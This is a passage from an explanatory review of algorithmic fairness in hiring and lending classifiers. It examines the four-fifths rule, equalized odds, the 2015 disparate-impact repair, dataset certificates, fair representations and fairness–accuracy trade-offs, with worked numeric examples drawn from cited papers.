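| Share of qualified majority hired | 100% | 85% | 85% |

Perfect selection satisfies equality of opportunity but fails the four-fifths rule. To equalise the rates, the employer has to turn away 36 qualified majority applicants and hire 36 unqualified minority applicants. It could also reach a selection ratio of 1 by choosing carefully from the majority and at random from the minority. Hardt and colleagues note that this can happen without malice when an employer has little data on the minority.

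The four-fifths rule requires less than equal rates. In this example, the employer could pass by turning away 19 qualified majority applicants, whereas equal rates would require turning away 36. An employer who could prove that its choices tracked ability perfectly would also have a strong business necessity defence. The objection is therefore stronger against equal rates as a target than against the legal doctrine.

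Equality of opportunity can also produce odd results. The employer could hire 204 qualified majority applicants, 85 qualified minority applicants and 51 unqualified minority applicants. It would then select 85% of qualified applicants and 34% of all applicants in each group, satisfying both equality of opportunity and equal selection rates. But it would have passed over 15 qualified minority applicants in favour of unqualified ones.

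Equalized odds forbids this, because the employer hires 17% of the unqualified minority applicants and none of the unqualified majority applicants. But equalized odds is rarely compatible with equal selection rates. Suppose a rule selects a share t of the qualified and a share f of the unqualified in both groups. If the qualified make up a share q1 of the majority and q0 of the minority, the gap between the selection rates is

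(q1 − q0) × (t − f)

This is zero only if both groups have the same share of qualified people, or if the rule is no more likely to select a qualified person than an unqualified one.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, reach the same conclusion and give the example of a bank choosing which mortgage applications to examine. Of 2,000 younger applicants, 10% would repay on time, compared with 33% of 6,000 more experienced ones. A bank that picks 30% of everyone satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds, but only 660 of the 2,400 people it picks would repay on time, which is no better than picking at random. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking for such differences between groups before relying on equal selection rates.

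Hardt and colleagues compared the criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When they set the cut-offs to maximise a lender's profit, Black people who would not default had a much harder time getting loans than others who would not default. Equal selection rates reversed this disadvantage. The lender kept 92.8% of its maximum profit under equality of opportunity and 69.8% under equal selection rates. Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any account, partly to make the differences between criteria easier to see, so the figures are illustrative.

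The main weakness of equality of opportunity is that it requires knowing who is qualified. Employers do not learn how the people they rejected would have performed. If biased managers wrote the performance reviews, the "qualified" employees on record may be the ones those managers liked. Hardt and colleagues warn that the recorded outcome may be biased, and such bias can hide a growing gap between groups. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports an experiment that corrupted some of the correct answers for software that outlines objects in images. As the corruption increased, the gap measured against the corrupted answers shrank from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%.

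### Reordering people within a group

To equalise selection rates without disparate treatment, some methods use the protected attribute to train a model but not to make decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, point out that a model that is not given people's sex can raise women's selection rate only by rewarding traits that are more common among women.

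They demonstrated this on 2,000 simulated job applicants. Men averaged 11 years' experience and women averaged 5. Women also tended to have longer hair, but past hiring had depended only on experience. One of these methods nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. Because their hair was short, several women with at least 12 years' experience lost jobs they would otherwise have had, while some less experienced men with long hair benefited.

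Lipton and colleagues then used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at similar rates, so the researchers simulated past bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The method meant to correct this bias changed 43 students from admitted to rejected. Five of them were women, all with attributes more typical of male applicants. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) explains that the method favoured sub-fields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over male-dominated ones such as machine learning.

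Lipton and colleagues prefer a separate cut-off for each group, which selects the highest-rated people in both. They list the 2015 repair as an alternative but did not test it. Their criticism does not apply to repairing a single column, because that is equivalent to using separate cut-offs. In the SAT example, a cut-off of 550 on the repaired scores selects the same people as original cut-offs of 650 for women and 450 for men. Repairing hair length would also make it useless as a sign of sex, at least on its own, so a model would be unlikely to favour people for it.

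When the data has several columns, the repair can still change how people rank against each other. Suppose an employer adds each applicant's test score to their interview score. The test scores have the same distributions as in the SAT example. The interview scores are distributed identically for men and women, so the repair doesn't change them.

| | Test | Interview | Total | Repaired test | New total |
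|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 650 | 500 | 1,150 | 550 | 1,050 |
| Beth | 550 | 590 | 1,140 | 475 | 1,065 |

Anna still has the higher test score and Beth the higher interview score, but Beth now has the higher total. The repair has shrunk the gaps between women's test scores by a quarter and stretched the gaps between men's by half, so the employer cannot restore the original order in both groups by reweighting the test. This is a smaller problem than rewarding long hair, because both scores are presumably relevant to the job.

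Preserving the order within a group can also be wrong. In *Reranking individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) prove that a correction should change this order only if the bias has distorted it. If women earn 10% less than equally educated men at every level of education, a lower cut-off for women is enough. But if managers had marked down only mothers, a fair correction would move some mothers ahead of other women. The repair could not do this to a column of managers' ratings, because it would keep the women in the order the managers gave them.

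### Two assumptions about measured differences

Friedler and colleagues argue that whether a method is fair depends on how the data relate to the traits that matter. A college might want to admit people with intelligence and grit, but it sees only test scores, grades and survey answers. Because nobody can observe the traits themselves, any claim that the college's decisions are fair requires an assumption about those traits.

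One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the data accurately reflect people's real traits. Formally, the distance between any two people in the data is within a small error of the real distance. A college that believes this should treat applicants with similar scores alike, as Dwork and colleagues propose. The repair would then be unfair, because it gives different scores to a woman and a man who both scored 500 and have the same ability.

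The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that every group has nearly the same distribution of the real traits. Formally, the earthmover distance between any two groups' real traits is close to zero. Any large gap in scores must then come from biased measurement. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT work differently for African American students. They place the 2015 repair under this assumption and describe methods that alter the data as attempts to reconstruct the real traits. Under this assumption, the man who scored 500 is more able than the woman who scored 500.

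"We're all equal" can also mean that the college has decided not to count a real difference between the groups at the time of the decision, because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of their local school. Friedler and colleagues treat both meanings as one assumption because the mathematics is the same. But they need different defences, because a better test could disprove the claim that the groups have equal ability but not the claim that a difference in ability should not count. The practical results may differ too, since a student who was never taught algebra may have great potential and still struggle in a course that requires it.

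Friedler and colleagues prove that if "we're all equal" is true, any rule that gives the groups nearly the same distribution of outcomes is non-discriminatory, meaning that it does not distort the differences between groups much more than the differences within them. The proof relies mostly on the assumption, which implies that the groups are already close together before the rule gives them similar outcomes. The theorem also covers an employer who picks minority applicants at random, so it does not resolve Dwork and colleagues' complaint about choosing the wrong people. The repair avoids random choice by preserving the order within each group, but this helps only if that order is right, which is a further assumption.

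A test can also exaggerate a real difference. Friedler and colleagues acknowledge that equal selection rates then discriminate against the group that is better at the task, while raw scores discriminate against the other group. Suppose two groups' average scores differ by 150 points, but only 40 points of that gap are real. A full repair would remove the real 40 points along with the 110 points of bias, and no repair would leave all the bias in place. A geometric repair with λ at 110/150, or about 0.73, would leave the right gap between the averages, but choosing that value requires knowing how much of the gap is real.

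The dataset cannot supply this number, because a biased test and a real difference can produce identical scores. Hardt and colleagues prove a related result about predicting who will repay a loan. In one imagined world, the best score combines a person's financial record with their race, or with a proxy such as the language they speak at home. In another, repayment depends only on wealth, which is correlated with race, and the best score uses wealth alone. Only the first score looks like profiling, but race, repayment and the score are related in exactly the same way in both worlds, so no test based on those three things can distinguish them.

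Evidence from outside the dataset can help. In *Griggs*, white employees without diplomas did good work, which suggested that the racial gap in diplomas was a poor guide to who could do the jobs at the plant. Such evidence is harder to find when the outcome is badly measured. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of predicting reoffending from arrest records when one group is more likely to be arrested for the same crime.

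According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), choosing a fairness criterion is also a moral decision, because every standard criterion contains assumptions about what counts as a benefit and who has an equal claim to it. Equality of opportunity in lending, for example, ignores what happens to people who default. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) objects that equal selection rates give two groups the same outcomes even if one has much better prospects. This objection is persuasive if the prospects are measured accurately, but someone who thinks the measurements are biased has no reason to accept it.

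*Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* (2025) uses a distinction from Wachter and colleagues (2021). Equalized odds is "bias-preserving" because it compares decisions with real-world records, which may reflect discrimination. A "bias-transforming" method is meant to reduce real-world bias instead of reproducing it. The repair is bias-transforming by this definition because it removes a measured gap whatever the cause.

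## Whether the test and the repair hold for every classifier

Feldman and colleagues claim that a certified dataset is safe with any classifier, even one that predicts something other than the recorded decisions. They also claim that a full repair makes it impossible to predict the protected attribute. Both claims fail for some datasets with only one or two columns.

### A dataset that passes the test and breaks the rule

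Suppose 8% of majority applicants and 4% of minority applicants have a pilot's licence, and the groups are alike in every other way. Bob's best predictor guesses "majority" for people with a licence and "minority" for everyone else. It is wrong about 92% of the majority and 4% of the minority, so its BER is (0.92 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.48.

If past decisions selected 30% of the minority, the threshold is 0.5 − 0.30/8 = 0.4625. Bob certifies the data because its balanced error rate, 0.48, is higher. But an employer who hires only people with a licence selects 4% of the minority and 8% of the majority, a ratio of 0.5.

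Theorem 4.1 is still true, because the licence rule's own β is 4%, which makes its threshold 0.495, and 0.48 is below that. Feldman and colleagues err by taking β from the recorded decisions and then certifying the data even for rules that select far fewer people.

We can work out how much the certificate does cover. With a best BER of 0.48, no rule can select the groups at rates more than 1 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.04 apart. For a ratio of 0.8 or less, the majority's rate must be at least 1.25 times the minority's, so the gap must be at least a quarter of the minority's rate:

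π0 / 4 ≤ 0.04, so π0 ≤ 0.16

The certificate therefore covers only rules that select more than 16% of the minority. An employer that hired 30% of minority applicants in a good year and 5% in a bad one would be covered only in the good year. The 16% limit is slightly higher than necessary for this dataset, since an employer that hires everyone with a licence and fills the other jobs at random passes once it selects more than about 14% of the minority.

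In an appendix, Menon and Williamson show that the connection between BER and the selection ratio is reliable in only one direction. If m is the share of the majority that a rule rejects, then

selection ratio = (2 × BER − m) / (1 − m)

When the BER is 0.5 or less, the ratio of the minority's selection rate to the majority's cannot exceed 2 × BER. A rule with a BER below 0.4 therefore breaks the four-fifths rule, whatever share of the minority it selects. The diploma rule in *Griggs* had a BER of 0.39, so its ratio could be at most 0.78; it was about 0.35.

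The reverse does not hold, because a rule with a very low ratio can have a BER as close to 0.5 as we like. Menon and Williamson prove this with a classifier that selects nobody. Its BER is 0.5, but it is a poor example because its selection ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. The pilot example avoids this problem. If only 0.08% of the majority and 0.04% of the minority had a licence, the BER would be 0.4998 and the ratio would still be 0.5.

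### A test that tracks the ratio

The weighted error that Menon and Williamson proposed as an alternative to BER corrects the test. For a cut-off τ, they set c = 1/(1 + τ), which is 5/9 when τ is 0.8, and score each rule by

risk = (1 − c) × (1 − π1) + c × π0

An employer who rejects everyone has a risk of 1 − c = 4/9, or about 0.444. Another rule has a lower risk only if 5 × π0 is less than 4 × π1, that is, if its selection ratio is below 0.8. Bob should therefore look for the rule with the lowest risk and certify the data only if no rule has a lower risk than rejecting everyone. Hiring only people with a pilot's licence has a risk of 4/9 × 0.92 + 5/9 × 0.04, or about 0.431, so Bob would refuse to certify the data.

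This test amounts to a condition on each combination of attributes. Let p(y|X=1) be the share of the majority with a particular combination y, and p(y|X=0) the share of the minority. If a rule starts selecting people with that combination, its risk changes by

5/9 × p(y|X=0) − 4/9 × p(y|X=1)

The change is negative only if p(y|X=1) / p(y|X=0) is above 1.25. If any combination has a ratio that high, an employer can break the four-fifths rule by selecting only people who have it. If none does, every possible selection adds up changes that are zero or positive, so no rule can beat rejecting everyone. The corrected test is therefore equivalent to requiring

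p(y|X=1) / p(y|X=0) ≤ 1.25 for every y

This is the positive likelihood ratio again, computed for each combination of attributes instead of for a hiring decision. For people with a pilot's licence, it is 0.08 / 0.04 = 2.

Menon and Williamson tried their score on the German Credit data, with customers split at age 25. They trained logistic regression models to predict the age group, after flipping some of the training labels at random to get models of varying quality. On customers held out from training, a model's risk was above 4/9 exactly when its selection ratio was above 0.8. This had to happen, because the two conditions are algebraically the same for any classifier. A certificate depends on training finding the worst rule in a dataset, which the experiment does not test.

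With real data, it is very hard to be confident that a dataset passes the corrected test. Rejecting everyone is always possible and has a risk of 4/9, so the lowest risk is never above 4/9. It is exactly 4/9 for every safe dataset, but it can be just below that for an unsafe one. Suppose one in 10,000 majority applicants belongs to a certain club and no minority applicants do. Hiring only members gives a ratio of zero, but a sample of 1,000 people will probably contain no members.

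No training method can find a pattern that is missing from the sample. Bob can honestly give a certificate only if he limits it, for example by stating the smallest share of the minority that a rule may select. The original test is still useful if he adds that limit.

Foulds and colleagues proposed a similar condition, differential fairness, which requires that the probability of each outcome differ between any two groups by a factor of at most e^ε. Setting ε to about 0.223 makes the factor 1.25. The condition applies in both directions and to rejections as well as selections, so it also protects the majority. It covers groups defined by several attributes at once, such as Black women.

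Differential fairness is a condition on decisions, not on data like the test above, but if the data meet the two-way condition, every decision based on them does too. A group's selection rate is the sum of its shares across the selected combinations, and if each share differs between groups by a factor of at most 1.25, so does the sum.

### Columns that are safe only on their own

The repair gives each column the same distribution in both groups, but it can leave differences in how the columns relate to each other. Suppose half of each group lives in the north of a town and half in the south. Everyone in the majority went to school on their own side of town, and everyone in the minority went to school on the other side. Each column has the same distribution in both groups, but a classifier can identify a person's group by comparing where they live with where they went to school.

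| | Home north, school north | Home north, school south | Home south, school north | Home south, school south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Minority | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

If we code north as 1 and south as 0, each column is half ones and half zeros in both groups, so the repair changes nothing. But anyone who compares the two columns can identify every person's group, so the best BER is 0. An employer who hires only people who lived and went to school in the north selects half of the majority and none of the minority.

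The three classifiers that Feldman and colleagues used would not detect this. In logistic regression and the linear SVM, any weight that improves the predictions for some of these people worsens them equally for others, so training leaves both weights at zero. Naive Bayes ignores how the columns combine, and each column has the same distribution in both groups. All three would have a BER of 0.5, so Bob would certify the data. A decision tree that split on home and then school would classify everyone correctly.

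A linear model could still produce the disparity. If past managers had hired only people with a northern home and a northern school, a linear SVM trained on their decisions would learn to add the two columns and require a total of 2. Its selection ratio would be zero. A linear SVM can therefore fail to predict group membership and still discriminate when it predicts who gets hired.

Real columns are unlikely to be this extreme, but correlations can easily differ between groups. Suppose an employer adds two fully repaired test scores. Both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The correlation between the tests is 0.8 in the majority and 0.2 in the minority, perhaps because one test is less reliable for minority applicants. Majority applicants are therefore more likely to do well on both tests, and a larger share of them have very high totals.

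| Lowest total selected | Majority selected | Minority selected | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 29.9% | 25.9% | 0.87 |
| 3 | 5.7% | 2.6% | 0.46 |

The repair works well here if the employer hires half the applicants, but badly if the employer hires one in twenty. Feldman and colleagues raised the ratio above 0.8 on all three of their datasets, so differences in correlation did not prevent the repair from working there. But they tested only a few classifiers, each at one selection rate.

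### Repairing the columns together

Gordaliza, del Barrio and colleagues (2019) repair all the columns at once. They treat each person as a point in a space with one dimension per column. They use optimal transport, the mathematics behind the earthmover distance, to match the points in one group with the points in the other so that the total movement between them is as small as possible. Both points in each matched pair then move to a point in between.

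In the town example, one of the plans that change the data least matches people who live on the same side of town. Their school values, 0 and 1, both become 0.5, and their home values stay the same. Half of each group ends up at (0, 0.5) and half at (1, 0.5). Nobody can tell the groups apart now, but the school column is useless because every value in it is 0.5. Another plan changes the data by the same amount and keeps the school column instead of the home column, so the method does not determine which column Alice loses.

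Del Barrio and colleagues compared this with column-by-column repair on the Adult data, using five numerical columns. They trained two models on 27,325 people, then repaired the data of 2,500 others and measured the models' selection ratios for women and men. The second model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

| Repair | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.48 |
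| One column at a time | 0.94 | 1.09 |
| Joint, one new value per person | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| Joint, with people split into weighted copies | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The result in the last row follows from the method. Splitting people into weighted copies makes the two repaired groups identical, so any rule would have a ratio of 1 on these 2,500 people. The margins of error for column-by-column repair also include 1, so the experiment does not show that this repair left a real disparity. Both models were trained on unrepaired data and could not learn patterns that the repair left behind, so a claim about every classifier could easily pass this test.

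Joint repair also matches the groups only in the sample. New applicants will have combinations of attributes that nobody in the sample had. With more columns, fewer people in the sample will resemble any given applicant, so the groups are likely to match less closely among new applicants.

*Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) has a narrower aim.

*Optimal Transport for Fairness* describes a repair that makes the data depend less on the protected attribute among people who share another characteristic, such as education level. After this repair, a rule can still select the groups at different overall rates if one group has a larger share of graduates.

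The random repair that del Barrio and colleagues proposed limits the disparity for every classifier. It replaces each person's values with the fully repaired ones with probability λ, so no classifier can select the groups at rates that differ by more than 1 − λ.

The guarantee from partial repair is limited. By the same arithmetic as in the pilot example, a maximum gap of 1 − λ ensures that a classifier meets the four-fifths rule only if it selects more than 4 × (1 − λ) of the minority. At λ = 0.8 that threshold is 80%, and a classifier that selects 80% of the minority passes anyway. Covering an employer who selects 20% of the minority would take a λ of 0.95. Protecting against every classifier takes far more repair than protecting against one. On the Adult data, logistic regression needed a λ of only 0.3 to reach the four-fifths level, allowing for sampling error.

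### Certificates for learned representations

Later researchers have mostly replaced the attributes with a learned representation, a new set of numbers that a model computes from each person's data to keep what is useful for prediction and hide the protected attribute. Their guarantees limit the difference between the groups' selection rates, not the ratio that the four-fifths rule uses. If the difference is at most T, a classifier is certain to pass the four-fifths rule only if it selects at least 4T of the minority. A limit of 20 points or more therefore adds nothing, because a classifier that selects at least 80% of the minority passes whatever the majority's rate is.

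In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) first estimate how common each combination of attributes is in each group. They then train two reversible transformations, one for each group, that make the groups' distributions similar. Because the transformations are reversible, the researchers can calculate how common any transformed value is in each group. The best possible predictor of group membership chooses the group in which the value is more common, so they can work out its accuracy without training it.

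On the Adult data, this gave a limit of 61.12% on how accurately anyone could predict gender. A neural network reached 59.56%. Balunović and colleagues also tested three methods that train a representation against a particular predictor until that predictor fails. With one method, the predictor used in training was right 50% of the time, but a new one was right 85% of the time. The new predictors needed only a larger network or simple preprocessing of the data.

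A limit of 61.12% still allows a gap of 2 × 0.6112 − 1, or about 22 points, so it does not guarantee compliance with the four-fifths rule for any employer who could otherwise break it. Particular classifiers can have much smaller gaps than the limit allows. On a dataset of health records, the method cut one classifier's gap from 39 points to 8.

The limit also depends on accurate estimates of the distributions. Balunović and colleagues prove that small errors in the estimates can raise the true gap only slightly, but they admit that the size of the errors often can't be calculated. They suggest that regulators create a framework for making these estimates.

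Jovanović and colleagues avoid this assumption by sorting people into cells and treating everyone in a cell alike. They form the cells with a decision tree that favours splits that separate good outcomes from bad ones while keeping the groups mixed within each cell.

Suppose three cells hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the minority, and 40%, 35% and 25% of the majority. The largest gap any classifier can produce in this sample is 10 points, which comes from selecting everyone in the second and third cells (60% of the majority and 50% of the minority). Jovanović and colleagues then add a margin for sampling error, so that the limit holds for the wider population with 95% confidence.

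In one test on the health data, a classifier had a gap of 26.2 points, and the certified limit was 39.1. The researchers trained 24 more classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below the limit. This supports the certificate, but a limit of 39.1 points is too loose to guarantee the four-fifths rule. When they reused representations for five other health predictions, the certified limits ranged from 12 to 73 points. Even the 12-point limit guarantees the four-fifths rule only for classifiers that select at least 48% of the minority. Larger datasets give tighter limits because the margin for sampling error shrinks.

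*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* lets users choose the maximum gap and how confident they want to be that the gap stays within it. The method, FRG, trains a representation on most of the data, then trains a predictor of the protected attribute and measures the gap that predictor produces on people held back from training. If the gap plus a margin for error exceeds the user's limit, FRG reports that it found no solution. It does not try again on the same people, because repeated attempts would eventually pass by luck.

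On the Adult data, the researchers set limits of 4 to 16 points with 90% confidence. The representations met these limits in at least 90% of runs, and FRG found a solution in at least 90%. A limit of 4 points would ensure that employers meet the four-fifths rule if they select at least 16% of the minority, so it is far more useful than the earlier certificates. But each setting had only 20 runs, and even 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 14%.

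FRG also has Bob's original problem, because its guarantee depends on having the best possible predictor of the protected attribute, but the researchers have only the one they trained.

*Deep Fair Learning* (2025) also limits the guarantee, in this case to a specified class of models. It bounds the gap for every model in the class, however someone trains it, and the bound loosens as the class grows to include more complex models. This limit is reasonable if Alice controls which model she uses. Jovanović and colleagues object to such restrictions because whoever prepares the data usually cannot stop someone else from choosing a model outside the class.

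Cells would also let Bob check the ratio directly, using the condition derived from Menon and Williamson's test. Suppose 10,000 people are sampled from each group, and each of 20 cells holds 5% of each sample. Allowing for sampling error in all 20 cells, Bob could be about 95% confident that no cell was more than 1.2 times as common in the majority as in the minority. That is below 1.25, so every rule based on the cells would satisfy the four-fifths rule, however few people it selected. However, Alice could no longer distinguish between people in the same cell.

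## Whether repair must cost accuracy

Hiding people's group membership removes information from a dataset, and some of that information may help predict who will repay a loan or do a job well. How much accuracy a classifier loses depends on the dataset and on how far the repair goes. It also depends on whether the recorded outcomes are right, because a model can score worse on biased records while making better decisions.

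### The 2015 results

Feldman and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy using utility, which is one minus the balanced error rate in predicting the recorded outcome. This rate is the average of the error rates for the two outcomes, such as high and low income, rather than for the two groups.

A full repair for gender lowered the utility of a linear SVM on Adult from about 74% to 72%. On German Credit, a full repair for age group lowered it from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than chance. Approving every customer would also have given a utility of 50%, with a selection ratio of exactly 1.

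Feldman and colleagues suspect that the recorded decisions in the two datasets explain the difference, and they note that other methods also lost accuracy on German Credit. But the repair keeps people in the same order within each age group, so a column that separates good risks from bad ones among older customers should still do so after the repair. A fall to chance would make sense if the columns predicted credit risk only by revealing age, which seems unlikely. The cause may instead be the small sample. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) also reports erratic results on German Credit and attributes them to the dataset having only 1,000 customers.

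The Ricci data record exam scores but not how well anyone did the job. Feldman and colleagues therefore treated the pass/fail results from the unrepaired scores and the original pass mark as correct. Utility starts at 100% by definition and falls whenever the repair changes who passes. This experiment cannot show whether a repair would have promoted worse firefighters, and Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the exam may not measure ability perfectly.

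Feldman et al. also repaired the Adult dataset for race and gender together. The loss of utility was close to the larger of the losses from repairing for race alone and for gender alone, rather than their sum. They think this is partly because Adult is large enough to leave plenty of people in each combination of race and gender.

Feldman and colleagues also compare their repair with three earlier methods on German Credit and Adult. One added a penalty for prejudice to logistic regression, one modified naive Bayes, and one learned a new representation of the data. They report that, for any level of fairness, some partial repair gave higher accuracy than these methods. However, they took the results for these methods from other researchers' implementations, which used an ordinary logistic regression as the baseline. The logistic regression Feldman and colleagues used was already much fairer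 and more accurate than that baseline before any repair, so some of their advantage did not come from the repair. They suggest that giving the two outcomes equal weight may explain the difference.

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) made a fairer comparison in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* by combining the same small neural network with each of nine methods, including the 2015 repair and three of their own. They used Adult and datasets on reoffending and law school admissions, and repeated each test on 50 random splits. The repair gave satisfactory accuracy but did not fully equalise selection rates. Their own method of altering the training data, which changes how many people with each outcome come from each group, gave a better balance between the two.

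This result is only weak evidence against the repair. Zeng and colleagues varied λ from 0.05 to 0.95, so they never tried a full repair. They also describe the repair as changing the recorded outcomes, which the 2015 method does not change.

### When a cost is unavoidable

Suppose an employer has 1,000 majority applicants, of whom 600 are qualified, and 1,000 minority applicants, of whom 300 are qualified. If it could identify the qualified applicants perfectly, it would hire 60% of the majority group and 30% of the minority group, for a selection ratio of 0.5. To raise the ratio to 0.8, it would have to knowingly reject some qualified majority applicants or hire some unqualified minority applicants.

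| | Majority hired | Minority hired | Selection ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect selection | 600 | 300 | 0.50 | 100% |
| More minority hires | 600 | 480 | 0.80 | 91% |
| Same number of hires | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 90% |
| Fewer majority hires | 375 | 300 | 0.80 | 88.75% |
| Equal rates | 600 | 600 | 1.00 | 85% |

The most accurate way to reach the required ratio is to hire 180 unqualified minority applicants, which makes 180 of the 2,000 decisions wrong and lowers accuracy by 9 points. Rejecting qualified majority applicants instead would take more wrong decisions, because each rejection changes the ratio by less. An employer with exactly 900 jobs has to do both and loses 10 points. Equalizing selection rates lowers accuracy by 15 points, because closing a gap of 300 people takes at least 300 wrong decisions.

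No repair or learning method can avoid these losses, because they follow from the number of qualified people in each group. In this example, a model that satisfies the four-fifths rule can be at most 91% accurate. But if a model classifies only 80% of applicants correctly, another model could be both fairer and more accurate.

### The fairness frontier

Menon and Williamson work out how the unavoidable cost depends on the data. For each level of fairness τ, they find the most accurate classifier that is at least that fair, and compare it with the most accurate classifier of all:

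F(τ) = lowest error with fairness of at least τ − lowest error with no such limit

The curve of F is the fairness frontier. It never falls as τ rises, because a stricter requirement leaves fewer classifiers to choose from. The frontier is a property of the problem, so a method can do worse than it but not better.

They also find the form of the best classifier. Let q(x) be the chance that a person with attributes x is qualified, and m(x) the chance that the person belongs to the majority. The classifier selects the person if

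q(x) − c > λ × (m(x) − c̄)

Here c is the ordinary cut-off, which is 0.5 if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and c̄ is a second cut-off that depends on the fairness measure. The parameter λ sets the strength of the correction and is not the λ of partial repair. Suppose both cut-offs are 0.5 and λ is 0.2. To be accepted, an applicant who is 90% likely to be from the majority then needs a 58% chance of being qualified, while an applicant who is 10% likely to be from the majority needs only a 42% chance. Lipton and colleagues' complaint about long hair applies to this rule, because the rule favours people with traits typical of the minority, whichever group they belong to.

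Repair reduces accuracy only through the decisions it changes, and the reduction is small for borderline cases. If someone has a 45% chance of being qualified, hiring them is right 45% of the time and rejecting them is right 55% of the time, so hiring them instead of rejecting them means 0.1 fewer correct decisions on average. For someone with a 5% chance, the loss is 0.9.

In the example above, each of the 180 extra minority hires turned a correct decision into a wrong one, because the employer knew for certain that they were unqualified. Suppose instead that the employer's model gave each of them a 45% chance of being qualified. Hiring them would then lose 18 correct decisions out of 2,000 on average, lowering accuracy by 0.9 points instead of 9. A fairness requirement can lower accuracy most when the selector is perfect, because a perfect selector has no borderline cases.

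A fairness requirement does not reduce accuracy if the most accurate classifier already meets it. Menon and Williamson prove that the loss of accuracy depends on how closely the outcome and the protected attribute align. In their example, people have a single attribute, spread evenly between −1 and 1. Everyone above 0 has the favourable outcome, and everyone above some value t belongs to the majority. If t is 0, the outcome matches group membership exactly, so the most accurate classifier selects the whole majority and none of the minority. If t is 0.5, the same classifier also selects a third of the minority, so a modest fairness requirement does not reduce accuracy. The loss is also smaller if group membership is hard to predict from the attributes.

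This could explain why repair reduced accuracy much less on Adult than on German Credit. The repair may also lose more accuracy than the frontier requires, because it equalises every column without checking whether the column helps to predict the outcome. Menon and Williamson's method uses one model to predict the outcome and another to predict the group, then combines them with the rule above. On German Credit, it generally did as well as a method that trains a single model under a fairness constraint, and made fewer errors at the strictest fairness levels. They did not compare it with the repair.

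The last steps towards equal selection rates tend to reduce accuracy the most, because the best classifier changes the borderline decisions first. Zeng and colleagues prove that each further point of reduction loses more accuracy as the gap between selection rates shrinks. In their simulated data, the best possible accuracy was 75.3% with a gap of 30 points, 74.6% with 20, 73.6% with 10 and 72.7% with none. This favours a partial correction if the employer only needs to meet the four-fifths rule. Menon and Williamson prove a similar result but warn that it does not cover the selection ratio itself.

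### When the records are wrong

So far, accuracy has meant agreement with the truth, but a real dataset contains only records. Suppose 100 majority and 100 minority applicants apply, and half of each group is qualified. The managers who kept the records marked all 50 qualified majority applicants as qualified, but only 25 of the 50 qualified minority applicants. The other 25 went to a college that the managers looked down on, so the college column identifies them.

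| Model | Majority selected | Minority selected | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the records | 50 | 25 | 100% | 87.5% |
| Selects everyone qualified | 50 | 50 | 87.5% | 100% |
| Copies the records and adds 25 unqualified minority applicants | 50 | 50 | 87.5% | 75% |

The second model equalized selection rates and gained 12.5 points of true accuracy, but an analyst who had only the records would conclude that equalizing the rates had lowered accuracy by 12.5 points. The third model has the same selection rates and the same accuracy on the records as the second, but it is the worst of the three because it selects the wrong people.

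Hiding the proxy can help a model select the qualified applicants. Suppose the 100 qualified applicants, and nobody else, have high test scores, but the managers recorded only 75 of them as qualified. Without the college column, a model can't distinguish those 75 from the other 25, so it selects all 100 and is right about everyone. Feldman and colleagues similarly write that lower accuracy may be desirable if the original accuracy came from discriminatory decisions.

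But the records would look the same if the managers had been right about the 25 people from that college. Deleting the column would then lower true accuracy by 12.5 points. Only outside evidence, such as how people from that college performed for another employer, can show whether the managers were right.

Wick et al. (2019), in *Unlocking fairness*, argued that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness is a false notion. According to *How to be fair?* (2024), they added increasing amounts of two kinds of bias to a dataset: label bias, which makes recorded outcomes wrong, and selection bias, which makes the people in the data unrepresentative. Their results supported the claim, but under selection bias every fairness method failed except a semi-supervised one, which also learns from people with no recorded outcome. *How to be fair?* also finds that reweighing, which gives some people more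 weight in training, corrects selection bias but not label bias. An employer therefore needs to know which kind of bias its data contain.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that a fairness constraint can sometimes recover the best classifier exactly. In their model, some of the minority's successes are missing from the data or mislabelled as failures. Suppose the best classifier would select 90 minority applicants, of whom 60 would succeed and 30 would fail. If two-thirds of the successes are missing, the data contain 20 successes and 30 failures, so a model trained to fit these data will reject all such applicants.

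Blum and Stangl's remedy is to require equality of opportunity on the biased records, which means the model must select the same share of recorded successes from each group. The best classifier still meets this requirement because the bias removes or mislabels successes at random, which doesn't change the share of them that the classifier selects. A model that rejects the whole minority would also have to reject the whole majority, which would produce many more errors. The method works for any amount of bias that doesn't erase every success, if the minority is at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier is wrong about fewer than a third of people.

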